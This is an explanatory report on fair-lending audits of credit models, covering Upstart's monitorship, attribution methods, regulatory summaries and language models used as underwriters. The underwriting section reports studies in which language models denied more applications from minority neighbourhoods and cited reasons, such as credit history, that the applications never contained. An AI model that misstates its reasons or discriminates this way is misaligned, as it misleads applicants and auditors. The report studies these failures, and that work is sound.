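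Something like this may have happened in mortgages. In a 2022 study summarised by Hurlin and colleagues, Fuster and coauthors used detailed administrative data on American home loans and found that machine learning widened the gap in interest rates between white and Asian borrowers on one side and Black and Hispanic borrowers on the other. A more flexible model predicted default better, but the groups did not benefit equally. The model may also have partly reconstructed race from combinations of other features, though the rent example shows that a gap can widen without any reconstruction.

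Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that American enforcement has concentrated on equal approvals and prices and neglected whether predictions are equally accurate for different groups. The two aims can conflict, since better data on a protected group can improve accuracy but widen the gap in approvals. A lender could also equalise approvals by accepting members of the group at random, which would leave some of them with loans they can't repay.

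Credit reports contain less information about racial and ethnic minorities, partly because their families had less access to credit. New kinds of data may therefore improve predictions most for these groups. USAID (2024) lists studies in which phone use, grocery purchases or behaviour on a website improved predictions of default. But better predictions can either narrow or widen the gap in approvals. Rent records improved predictions in both invented examples, but narrowed the gap in one and widened it in the other.

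### Drop-one analysis and wider searches

A lender that wants a less discriminatory alternative has to search the many models it could have built. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart, explains in its second report that for traditional scorecards, staff often did this by adding, dropping or substituting features one at a time.

In a drop-one analysis, an analyst removes one feature, retrains the model, and records the change in accuracy and in the adverse impact ratio. The analyst then puts the feature back and removes the next, so a model with forty features has to be retrained forty times. A feature is a good candidate for deletion if removing it lowers accuracy only a little and raises the ratio a lot.

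Drop-one analysis would have caught the problem at the phone-and-weekend lender. If staff remove either feature, the model can no longer distinguish the groups, so it predicts 80% repayment for everyone and approves every applicant. The ratio of the groups' approval rates then rises from 0 to 1.

The method fails when features duplicate one another. If that lender also recorded screen size, which reveals whether someone used a phone, dropping either the device or screen size alone would change nothing because the other would replace it. Staff would have to remove both at once, and with forty features there are more than a trillion possible sets to try.

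Lenders with complex models use software that tests only promising sets of features. For each set, the software trains a model, adjusts its settings, and measures its accuracy and the gap between groups. The search can succeed because many models often predict about equally well but approve different people. The lender can discard any model that is less accurate and has a wider gap than another, then choose from the rest.

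### The search at Upstart

Upstart's models assess applicants for personal loans using their education as well as ordinary credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

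Before the testing began, Upstart changed how it used education. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance exam scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students had the same graduate income, on average, as other colleges.

In its process audit of Upstart, the monitor found no single feature that appeared to act as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, although the method couldn't test combinations that the model created internally. But in the outcome audit, the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, both in early 2021 and a year later. The parties' announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), reports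 both results. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

A ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives. Relman Colfax chose this stricter version of the four-fifths rule partly because a lender can change an automated model and measure the effect much more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test.

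Under an arrangement with the CFPB, described in the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*, Upstart had already compared its model with a hypothetical one that used traditional features and no machine learning. The monitor, Relman Colfax, instead asked whether a version of Upstart's own model could perform about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), focuses on two candidate models.

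| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models significantly improved the approval ratio for Black applicants. The public report omits the ratios to protect Upstart's business information but states that Model 4 would bring every group to at least 0.90, which suggests that Model 2 would have left Black applicants below that level. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model. Model 4 resulted in fewer rejections of applicants who would repay but more loans to applicants who would default.

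The monitor also set conditions to protect other groups. An alternative model could not create a new gap large enough to trigger a search, or make predictions meaningfully less accurate for another group, but it could slightly widen a small gap. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 would be acceptable even if it lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

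These gains are only predictions. Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so neither alternative went into use. The monitor also did not check whether Model 2 would be less accurate for some other group, the kind of harm that most concerns Caro and colleagues.

### How much accuracy may a lender give up?

The effects test required an alternative model to serve Upstart's business need "as well" as the existing one. The monitor thought Model 2 would do so and Model 4 probably wouldn't. Upstart rejected the method the monitor used to reach that judgement.

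Both sides began with cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on borrowers it hasn't seen. The lender divides its records into parts, trains the model on all but one of them, and measures the error on the part left out, repeating this until each part has had its turn. Let $b_k$ be the existing model's error on part $k$ and $a_k$ the alternative's. The monitor accepted an alternative if

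$$\bar{a} - \bar{b} \le \text{SE}(\bar{b}),$$

where the bars indicate averages and SE is the standard error, a measure of how much the existing model's average would vary from one validation to another. For Upstart this was 10 points. Model 2 fell within the limit and Model 4 did not.

Upstart looked at the differences $a_k - b_k$ instead. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts are 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on every part. The standard error of the existing model's average is about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart would reject it because it was worse on every part.

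Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate. An unusual batch of borrowers raises both models' errors, and subtracting one model's error from the other's cancels out that effect. But a difference can be consistent and still be too small to matter to the business.

The monitor's limit has a different weakness. It depends on how precisely the lender can measure its own model. With the 15 or more measurements that Upstart normally used, the limit would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would still have passed, barely. A lender with more precise measurements would only have to accept a smaller loss of accuracy, even if its business needs were the same.

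The monitor also tested whether small differences last. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model did 8.9 points worse than the other on held-out loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts. This is evidence that a measured advantage can fade, but the monitor chose which features to remove using data that included the 2019 loans, which may have helped the less discriminatory model.

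The estimated loss of profit was also uncertain. It assumed that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which favours that model over any competitor, and it left out people who would have repaid but whom the models would reject. The losses would fall on banks and investors, while Upstart would collect more fees. Upstart replied that it depends on the banks' and investors' money and that they are very sensitive to accuracy.

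The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the two sides were still at an impasse. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a test before every model update and the 0.90 trigger. It had also developed a search method that uses a second model to detect and reduce gaps in the first during training. But because of the cost, it planned to use this method for approval gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. Upstart says its approach can reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

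Relman Colfax warns that if a lender accepts only alternatives that perform exactly as well as its existing model, even elaborate testing may become "window-dressing". This is convincing, because the lender has already tuned that model for its chosen measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will score a little worse. But it doesn't follow that 10 points was the right allowance.

A more defensible standard, which the monitor also mentions, is the loss of accuracy the lender accepts elsewhere. Some institutions keep using a model until a standard measure of its accuracy falls by more than 5%. Such a lender can't plausibly call a 2% fall unacceptable when the purpose is to narrow a racial gap. No court has decided which standard applies to a search like this one. The CFPB's 2026 rule makes a ruling under the credit act less likely, though one could still come under housing or state law.

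### Choosing a model for its effect on groups

A lender that compares fifty models and picks one because it approves more Black applicants is directly open to the objection that looking for a smaller racial gap is a decision based on race, and so disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had broken employment law by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of how they differed by race. An applicant whom the old model would have approved and the new one rejects might make a similar complaint.

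Relman Colfax describes the search as using knowledge of a model's likely effects on protected groups to develop alternatives that are neutral between them. The lender uses information about groups to choose a model, but the model then scores every applicant by the same rule. The decision in *Ricci* allows for this distinction. The firefighters had already taken the exam, but the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Similarly, when a lender compares models before using any of them, no applicant loses a result they already had.

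This reply is weaker if the lender checks only whether the final model is group-blind. Suppose the lender whose applicants have short or long credit histories can add either rent records or the device-and-day pair that identifies everyone's group. With the pair, it would approve all of group B and reject group A's short-history applicants, as the lender that used group membership did. A search for the model with the highest approval rate for group B would select this model (100%) over the one with rent records (85%). Using the pair would probably be illegal, because Regulation B's ban on intentional proxies also covers proxies meant to help a group.

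Rent records are much easier to defend, because they predict repayment within each group. People in A who pay their rent on time benefit from the new model just as people in B do. To show that rent records predict repayment in both groups, the lender needs each group's repayment rates by rent record, so it has to keep the demographic data that its model is not allowed to use.

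## Can an auditor tell how a complex model reasons about an applicant?

An auditor can usually estimate which features raised or lowered an applicant's score. Using those estimates to show that a model treats two groups differently is much harder. Researchers have tried comparing the explanations for similar people in different groups, but the same rule can produce very different explanations for people whose features barely differ. A surprising difference between explanations is therefore a good reason to investigate a feature, but weak evidence of unfair treatment.

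The invented lenders use one or two features, so anyone can see how their models work. A real model may combine hundreds. Researchers have also begun to test language models as underwriters. These models can give reasons for a decision in plain English, but those aren't always the real reasons.

### Dividing a score among the features

Feature attribution starts from a reference score, such as the average for all applicants. It then takes the difference between that score and one applicant's score and divides it among the features. The best-known method for complex models is SHAP. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* explains that SHAP measures how much changing individual features affects the result.

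The lender that records only device and day of application shows how this works. Its average predicted repayment rate is 80%, but someone in group A who applied on a phone on a weekday gets 90%. Neither feature accounts for the extra ten points alone, since phone users and weekday applicants both average 80%. SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. With two features, the device's share is

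$$\phi_{\text{device}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{device}) - v(\text{none})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{day})\right],$$

where $v$ is the average prediction for people who match the applicant on the features in brackets. This comes to half of zero plus half of ten, or 5 points, and the day gets the other 5. Someone in group B who applied on a phone at the weekend has a predicted rate of 70%, so each feature gets −5. Using a phone counts for one applicant and against the other.

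Integrated gradients is another method, suited to neural networks. It moves in small steps from a reference applicant $b$ to the real applicant $x$ and adds up how much each feature moves the score $f$ along the way:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{b+\alpha(x-b)} d\alpha$$

If the model gives a fixed number of points for each unit of a feature, this is the number of points multiplied by the applicant's distance from the reference.

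The measured contribution of income therefore depends on the reference the auditor chooses. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, compare an applicant who earns $60,000, from a group with an average income of $50,000, with one who earns $62,000, from a group with an average of $55,000. Suppose the model gives both applicants one point per thousand dollars. If the auditor measures each applicant from their own group's average, income contributes 10 points for the first and 7 for the second. Income then seems to help the second applicant less, although that person earns more and the model applies the same rule to both. If the auditor measures both from $50,000, the contributions are 10 and 12, and the difference of 2 points matches the $2,000 difference in income.

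The reference also affects the reasons a rejected applicant is given. Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors they actually considered or scored. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes one method that the official commentary accepts, which is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives someone 40 points for income and 30 for credit history, and the averages for all applicants are 50 and 35. The main reason for rejection is then income, with a shortfall of 10 against 5. If the lender used the averages for approved applicants, say 54 and 48, the main reason would be credit history, with a shortfall of 18 against 14, though both reasons describe the same scorecard accurately.

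For a complex model, the attributions are also approximations. Some tools build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one, and explain the surrogate instead. FinRegLab notes that explanations of a single decision tend to be more accurate than explanations of a whole model, because a small part of a complex model is more likely to behave like a simple one. In 2022 the CFPB warned lenders that reasons drawn from approximate models might not be accurate enough to satisfy Regulation B.

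Different explanation methods can also give different answers. According to O'Shaughnessy, data scientists have no reliable way to choose between methods that disagree, and tend to favour the one that fits their intuition. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method gave almost perfectly correlated results in their fairness test. But they made this comparison on logistic regressions, which are simple enough that the methods ought to agree.

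### Comparing explanations across groups

Wang and colleagues test whether a model uses the same decision logic for both groups. They pick 50 people at random from each group and pair each one with the most similar person in the other group, which makes 100 pairs. They then use SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction for each person in the pairs.

The next step is to measure the distance between the two groups' sets of attributions, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. To see whether chance could explain the distance, the auditor shuffles the group labels many times. The model's score is the p-value,

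$$p = \Pr(\text{distance after shuffling} \ge \text{actual distance}).$$

A score near 1 means that the two groups' explanations look alike, and a model fails if it scores 0.05 or less.

The researchers used nine datasets to build fair and unfair neural networks, then ran the test on them. All the unfair models scored 0.012 or less, and eight of the nine fair ones scored above 0.9, so the test can detect a model that clearly uses sex or race. The results are less informative about hidden proxies, because for most datasets the researchers built the fair models from features only weakly correlated with the protected characteristic. Device and day would both have met that standard. The test would probably still catch that pair, because the attributions would be +5 for each matched applicant in group A and −5 for each one in group B.

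The fair model that scored badly, at 0.525, used the German credit data. That dataset has 1,000 people, and the researchers looked for matches among the 200 set aside for testing. Many of the people they paired were not very similar, so their explanations differed too. When they searched all 1,000 people, the matches improved and the score rose to 0.708. They recommend searching among at least 1,000 people.

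The test usually agreed with outcome measures. Six of the nine fair models had gaps below 10 points in approvals (or other favourable predictions), equal opportunity and equalized odds. All nine unfair models had gaps above 10 points in approvals, but the researchers had altered the data or the training for six of them to make sure they were unfair.

The score and the gap in predictions sometimes gave conflicting results. A model trained in the ordinary way on the COMPAS data passed easily, scoring 0.619, but its predictions differed by 23.9 points between Black defendants and others. A model trained on law students' records scored 0.422 but had a gap of 20.1 points between white and non-white students.

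Passing this test is weak evidence of consistent reasoning. A p-value of 0.422 means only that the test found no clear difference in 100 pairs, and when the researchers used fewer pairs, the test was worse at detecting the models they had built to be unfair. The invented lender that requires a long credit history would also get a perfect result, because every short-history applicant in group A has an exact match in group B, and history lowers both applicants' scores by 11.9 points from the average. The attribution describes the model correctly, but it wouldn't show that the model's scores are too high for these applicants in A and too low for those in B.

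An auditor can learn more by running the test on each feature separately. On American census data, the test always selected sex and a feature called "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". Wang and colleagues then retrained all nine unfair models without the selected features. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average, and the gaps in outcomes generally narrowed. On most datasets the selected features varied from run to run, so an auditor would still need to investigate them.

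### Same outcome, different reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard compare pairs of applicants instead of whole groups. They match each applicant with the person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome, such as good or bad credit, and the most similar finances. They then calculate integrated gradients for both from the same reference point and compare the results.

If $u$ and $v$ are the two lists of attributions, the difference between them is

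$$\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert} - \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

Dividing each list by its own length removes the size of the effects and leaves only their proportions. The result is 0 if the features matter in the same proportions for both people, and 1 if every effect is reversed. Popoola and Sheppard call a large difference hidden bias when the model makes the same prediction for both people, because comparing outcomes wouldn't reveal it.

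They trained a model with their own method, which penalises such differences, and compared it with an ordinary model and five that used established methods for making outcomes fairer. The table shows the share of people whom they classed as receiving the same outcome but through different reasoning.

| | German credit data | US mortgage data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 67.9% | 50.7% |
| Three of the outcome-fairness methods | 89.9–91.6% | 49.7–52.0% |
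| The other two outcome-fairness methods | 68.0–71.4% | 51.5–52.7% |
| Popoola and Sheppard's method | 17.1% | 1.0% |

In the German data, the three fairness methods mostly changed the predictions and left the reasoning as inconsistent as before. The ordinary model reasoned differently about roughly 92% of people than about their matches, about the same share as under the fairness methods. That total includes about 24% of people whose predictions also differed from their matches'. If they are left out, making outcomes fairer seems to make reasoning less consistent.

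The three methods also predicted poorly on these data. They ranked good risks above bad ones only 51% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They didn't make outcomes much fairer either. Their gaps in error rates between men and women ranged from 18 to 34 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary model. So they are poor examples of models that pass an outcome audit and fail a process audit.

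The mortgage result is a better example. The ordinary model's approval rates for white and non-white applicants differed by only 2.8 points, and its error rates by 0.6, yet it was counted as reasoning differently about roughly half of the applicants than about their matches. But that model ranked approvals above denials 99.8% of the time, which is suspiciously accurate. Public mortgage records show what the lender decided, not whether the borrower repaid, so the model was presumably learning to copy lenders' decisions, perhaps from features that revealed them.

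Popoola and Sheppard also suggest that consistent reasoning leads naturally to fair outcomes. When they trained a model on the German data for accuracy and consistency alone, the gap in error rates between men and women fell to zero. There is a less encouraging explanation. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of approved people who are good risks ($P$) with the share of good risks whom the model approves ($R$). In the German data 70% of people are good risks, so a model that approves everyone would get

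$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.8235.$$

This is exactly the score they report. The model very likely approved everyone or nearly everyone, like the invented lender that deleted its only feature. The researchers also observe that stronger pressure for consistency moved the model towards giving everyone almost the same prediction.

### Different explanations from one rule

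Both measures assume that similar people should have similar explanations. If a model uses group membership, different attributions for two otherwise identical people are good evidence that it treats the groups differently. But a group-blind model gives identical attributions to any two people with identical features, as long as the auditor uses the same reference point for both. If its attributions differ within a matched pair, the two people must have different features, and the auditor has to decide whether the differences in features justify the different attributions.

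An auditor can find that income carries more weight for one group than for another even when the lender applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a lender gives applicants with small debts one point for every thousand dollars they earn above $50,000, and applicants with large debts three points, because income matters more to someone with a lot to repay. Two people who earn $60,000 could then get 10 and 30 points. If one group has more debt, income will carry more weight for that group on average. An auditor who matched people on both income and debt would find no difference between the groups.

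The matching in Popoola and Sheppard's study was much looser than that. For the German data, they list seven matching features, including the size and length of the loan, the applicant's age and the number of existing loans. The list doesn't include savings or past repayment, although the dataset contains both. Two matched applicants could have had very different savings, and a model that took this into account would have counted as reasoning differently about them.

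Even close matches can look very different because the measure ignores the size of the effects. Suppose a model gives one point for each thousand dollars of income and one for each thousand of savings, and the average applicant has $50,000 in income and $10,000 in savings. One applicant earns $51,000 and has average savings, while another has average income and $11,000 in savings. The same rule gives them the same score, but the first applicant's extra point comes entirely from income and the second's entirely from savings, so their measured difference is 0.71. The average difference in the German data, under the ordinary model and the five fairness methods, was about 0.55.

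Popoola and Sheppard's invented dataset suggests that such false alarms are common. They generated 10,000 people whose outcomes all depended on the same weighted sum of ten financial features, plus some random noise, and not on group membership. The ordinary model predicted these outcomes almost perfectly, so it must have learned something close to the true rule. The measure still classed 39% of people as having the same outcome but different reasoning. They accept that differences in features can affect the measure, and say that better matches reduce the problem. However, they don't state how large a difference must be to count as different reasoning, so all of these percentages are hard to interpret.

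The device-and-day lender also applies one rule to everyone, but here the different attributions are a sign of a real problem, because the two features are useful only for identifying an applicant's group. An auditor can't use the attributions alone to distinguish this lender from the one that gives extra weight to the income of people in debt. The auditor also needs to know whether the features predict repayment within each group.

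### What should a regulator inspect?

An auditor who can't understand a whole model has to choose which part of it to examine. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021, revised 2023) studies this choice as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants the most accurate score. The regulator also wants a small gap between groups, but can see only a brief summary of the lender's model.

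The regulator could require a model simple enough to read in full, or it could allow a complex model and place limits on the summary. Blattner and colleagues work out when the second policy is better for the regulator. Let $f_L$ be the lender's ideal score and $f_R$ the regulator's. Suppose the regulator can understand only a weighted sum $x'\beta$ of a few features. It should allow the complex model if

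$$\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f_L - f_R - x'\beta)^2\right] < \min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f_R - x'\beta)^2\right].$$

The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that a brief summary leaves out, and the right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal score that a simple model cannot capture. If the lender and regulator disagree about only a few features, the regulator can control those and leave the rest to the lender.

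They tested this on about 300,000 American credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a complex model on more than 200,000 of the files, using 518 features, to predict whether each person would avoid default for two years. The summary was a regression of the model's scores on five features, and the regulator could set its weights. In one summary, the regulator reduced the weight on the percentage of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue, which lowered the predicted default rate by 1.1 points for every ten extra percentage points of overdue accounts.

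A general explanation used the five features that best summarised repayment overall, while a targeted one used the five that best predicted whether someone belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Blattner and colleagues then assumed that the lender approved everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repayment.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Prediction error |
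|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, limits on a general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, limits on a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

The complex model with a targeted explanation had almost no approval gap and was more accurate than either simple model. (In the results table, the gap under the regulator's simple model is 1.0 point, a reduction of about 3.5 points, but the paper's introduction gives the reduction as only 1.0 point.) The results were similar for a regulator worried about defaults in a recession, who would look at different features.

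This is good evidence that auditors should choose an explanation to suit their concern. A standard summary describes what drives scores in general, which may have little to do with what separates the groups. For instance, the regulator looked at a person's average credit card limit in the targeted explanation, but the general explanation left it out.

However, the limits on the targeted explanation eliminated more than half of the complex model's accuracy advantage over the lender's simple model. The average predicted repayment rate still differed by 4 points between the groups, which would matter if the lender used the scores to set interest rates. The sample also contained only people who had obtained a card, and the researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses.

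Blattner and colleagues' regulator also goes beyond inspecting the model by setting the weights in the summary to shrink the gap, whether or not the gap reflects a real difference in repayment. The method would therefore require lenders to balance outcomes by race, as the CFPB feared the effects test would. An auditor who only wants to know how a model works could still use the targeted explanation without adjusting the weights.

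A regulator that relies on summaries has to trust them, even though developers can deliberately make explanations misleading. An auditor therefore has good reason to want access to the model, or at least the ability to run applications through it.

### Language models as underwriters

A language model can read an application, decide on it and write out its reasons. These reasons are part of the model's output, so an auditor who reads them for a process audit also has to check whether they describe what produced the decision.

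*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail. It is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. A lender's explanation could easily be both, for example if the model rejected an applicant because of their neighbourhood but the explanation cited their credit history instead.

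*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on lending. The researchers took real mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. They copied each application and changed the copy's location to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, loan and debts stayed the same. They submitted the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small language models that anyone can download and run.

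Three of the four models denied the original applications significantly more often than the copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Meta's Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Only the neighbourhood had changed, so the gaps are strong evidence that it affected the decisions. But the application stated the percentage of minority residents outright, which most reviewers of a feature list would have removed, so the gaps aren't evidence of a subtle proxy.

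The stated reasons were often unsound. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and in 45.9% of denials for copies of the same applications set in white neighbourhoods. This reason had no basis for either group, because the applications contained no information about credit history. In many of the comparisons, three of the models also cited collateral more often for the minority neighbourhoods, although the loan was the same share of the property's value. Citing collateral is a little easier to defend, because location can affect how well a home holds its value.

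The fourth model, Mistral, would have passed an outcome audit, since it denied the originals and the copies at almost the same rate. But when it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the original and 2.6 for the copy. It included "other" among its reasons for 51.3% of these originals and 7.7% of the copies. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason like that, and it may not be specific enough for Regulation B. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Beyond Outcome Gaps* that, in simulated hiring committees of language models, fairly even hiring rates could hide unequal scrutiny of candidates.

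Agarwal and colleagues conclude that audits should examine the reasons models give as well as their decisions. This is right if the concern is what applicants are told. The reasons are weaker evidence of how Mistral reached its decisions, because the models had to state the decision before the reasons. Mistral's longer lists show that the neighbourhood affected its explanations, but not that it weighed the applications differently.

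Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably reduce the gap. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but slightly increased the gap for Qwen, another model. Under the same instruction, Llama cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods. A general reminder to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

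These results may not apply to the models a lender would use today. The four models were far smaller and less capable than the leading ones. They also had no credit scores, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would have with a full application. The researchers didn't use the message format that most of the models had been trained on, which could have weakened the effect of the instructions.

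Some evidence suggests that better models give more reliable explanations of their decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict what it would do in related cases. Explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led every predicting model to the wrong answer, about 7% of the time for leading models and 15% for very small ones. Explanations that usually help are useful to someone who wants to understand a model, but 7% is a high rate of serious error for letters that tell people why they were denied a loan.

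A lender could instead keep its ordinary scoring model and use a language model only to turn the feature attributions into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out that fluent writing can make an unfounded explanation more persuasive than a correct one, and checks each statement against the attributions. Even an accurate reason may not help the applicant much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested models on rules for public benefits and computer access, and found that they often gave a true reason for a denial but left out others that would have led to a second denial.

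An auditor who can submit applications doesn't have to rely on the stated reasons. Changing one fact and rerunning the application shows whether that fact matters, as it did for the neighbourhoods. But the auditor has to know which facts to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding facts that change a model's decisions but don't appear in its written reasoning, and applies it to 2,500 invented loan applications. For each possible influence, the method compares decisions on paired versions of the applications. It then discards any influence the model openly mentioned, leaving those the auditor would have missed by reading the reasons.

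## When is a gap in outcomes evidence of unfair treatment?

A gap between groups in approvals, prices or defaults is weak evidence of unfair treatment on its own, because a lender that holds everyone to the same standard will usually produce one. An auditor may still prefer to judge a complex model by its results, since its reasoning is hard to interpret. The evidence is stronger when the auditor compares people who pose the same risk, or can show that the lender rejected members of one group who met its own standard.

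The size of a gap in outcomes can depend heavily on which applicants are compared. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that American mortgage lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants in 2018 and 2019. Among applicants with similar finances, the gap was about two percentage points.

### One cutoff, two default rates

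When groups have different base rates of default, a lender that applies a single cutoff will usually approve them at different rates. An auditor might therefore look at defaults among approved borrowers instead. If a lender demands more of group B than of group A, the members of B it approves should be unusually safe. A low default rate among them would then suggest unfair treatment of B, and a high one would suggest favouritism.

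An invented example shows why this reasoning fails. A lender approves everyone whose default risk is below 10%. Half of A's approved applicants have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk. In B, one fifth have a 2% risk and four fifths have an 8% risk. The default rates among approved borrowers are

$$A: 0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 8\% = 5\%, \qquad B: 0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 8\% = 6.8\%.$$

The lender used the same cutoff for everyone, but group B's higher default rate makes it look as though the lender lowered its standards for B. The rate is higher only because more of B's borrowers are close to the cutoff. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A group's average includes many borrowers well inside the cutoff, and their outcomes don't show where the cutoff is.

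Comparing default rates can also hide discrimination. Suppose group A's borrowers default at a rate of 5%, and the lender approves everyone in A with an 8% risk of default. Group B has 100 applicants with a 2% risk and 400 with an 8% risk, and the lender approves the first 100 but rejects 300 of the 400. Half of B's borrowers then have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, so B's default rate is also 5%.

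Comparing applicants with equal risk would lead to the right conclusion about both lenders. Among people with an 8% risk, the first lender approves everyone in both groups, while the second approves everyone in A and a quarter of B. But auditors rarely know each applicant's true risk.

### Repayment that nobody observed

Equal opportunity avoids the need to estimate risk, but the missing repayment records of rejected applicants can make it useless.

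Consider again the lender that approves only applicants with long credit histories. Its records show that 1,330 borrowers in A and 760 in B repaid. It rejected 600 people in A and 1,200 in B, and the records don't rule out that all of them would have repaid, or none. The approval rate among people who would repay could therefore be anywhere in these ranges:

$$A: \frac{1330}{1930} = 68.9\% \text{ to } 100\%, \qquad B: \frac{760}{1960} = 38.8\% \text{ to } 100\%.$$

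The true rates are 78.7% and 44.2%, but the ranges overlap so much that the auditor can't tell which group does worse. Assuming that rejected applicants would have behaved like similar approved ones doesn't help, because the lender has never approved anyone with a short history.

Caro and colleagues suggest filling in the missing data from other sources or with cheap randomised trials. Suppose this lender approved 100 short-history applicants from each group at random. About 60 in A and 80 in B would repay, a difference that chance would rarely produce in samples of that size. The auditor could then estimate how many good borrowers the lender was rejecting in each group.

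If one default cancels the profit on three repaid loans, as in the earlier example, the trial would cost the lender the profit on about 40 repaid loans. It would also leave about 60 people in default on loans the lender would normally have refused.

### Race from a surname and an address

To estimate an applicant's race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding starts with census figures on the racial make-up of each surname and adjusts them for where the person lives:

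$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

Here $r$ is a race, $s$ the surname and $g$ the neighbourhood. $\Pr(g \mid r)$ is the share of people of race $r$ who live in neighbourhood $g$.

In the 2010 census, about 48% of Americans named Williams were Black and 46% were white, so the name alone hardly distinguishes the two groups. Suppose an applicant named Williams lives in a neighbourhood that is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. If we leave out other races, the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is $48 \times 3 / (48 \times 3 + 46 \times 1)$, or about 76%.

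The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. Even accurate estimates can mislead an auditor. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an 80% chance of being Black, another 1,000 each have a 20% chance, and all the applicants who aren't Black are white. The lender approves 56% of the first group and 74% of the second. At least two very different policies would produce these figures.

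| | Lender approves by race: 50% of Black applicants, 80% of white | Lender approves by neighbourhood: 56% in one, 74% in the other |
|---|---|---|
| True approval gap | 30 points | 10.8 points |
| Estimate if the auditor assigns each person to the likelier race | 18 points | 18 points |
| Estimate if the auditor weights each person by the probabilities | 10.8 points | 10.8 points |

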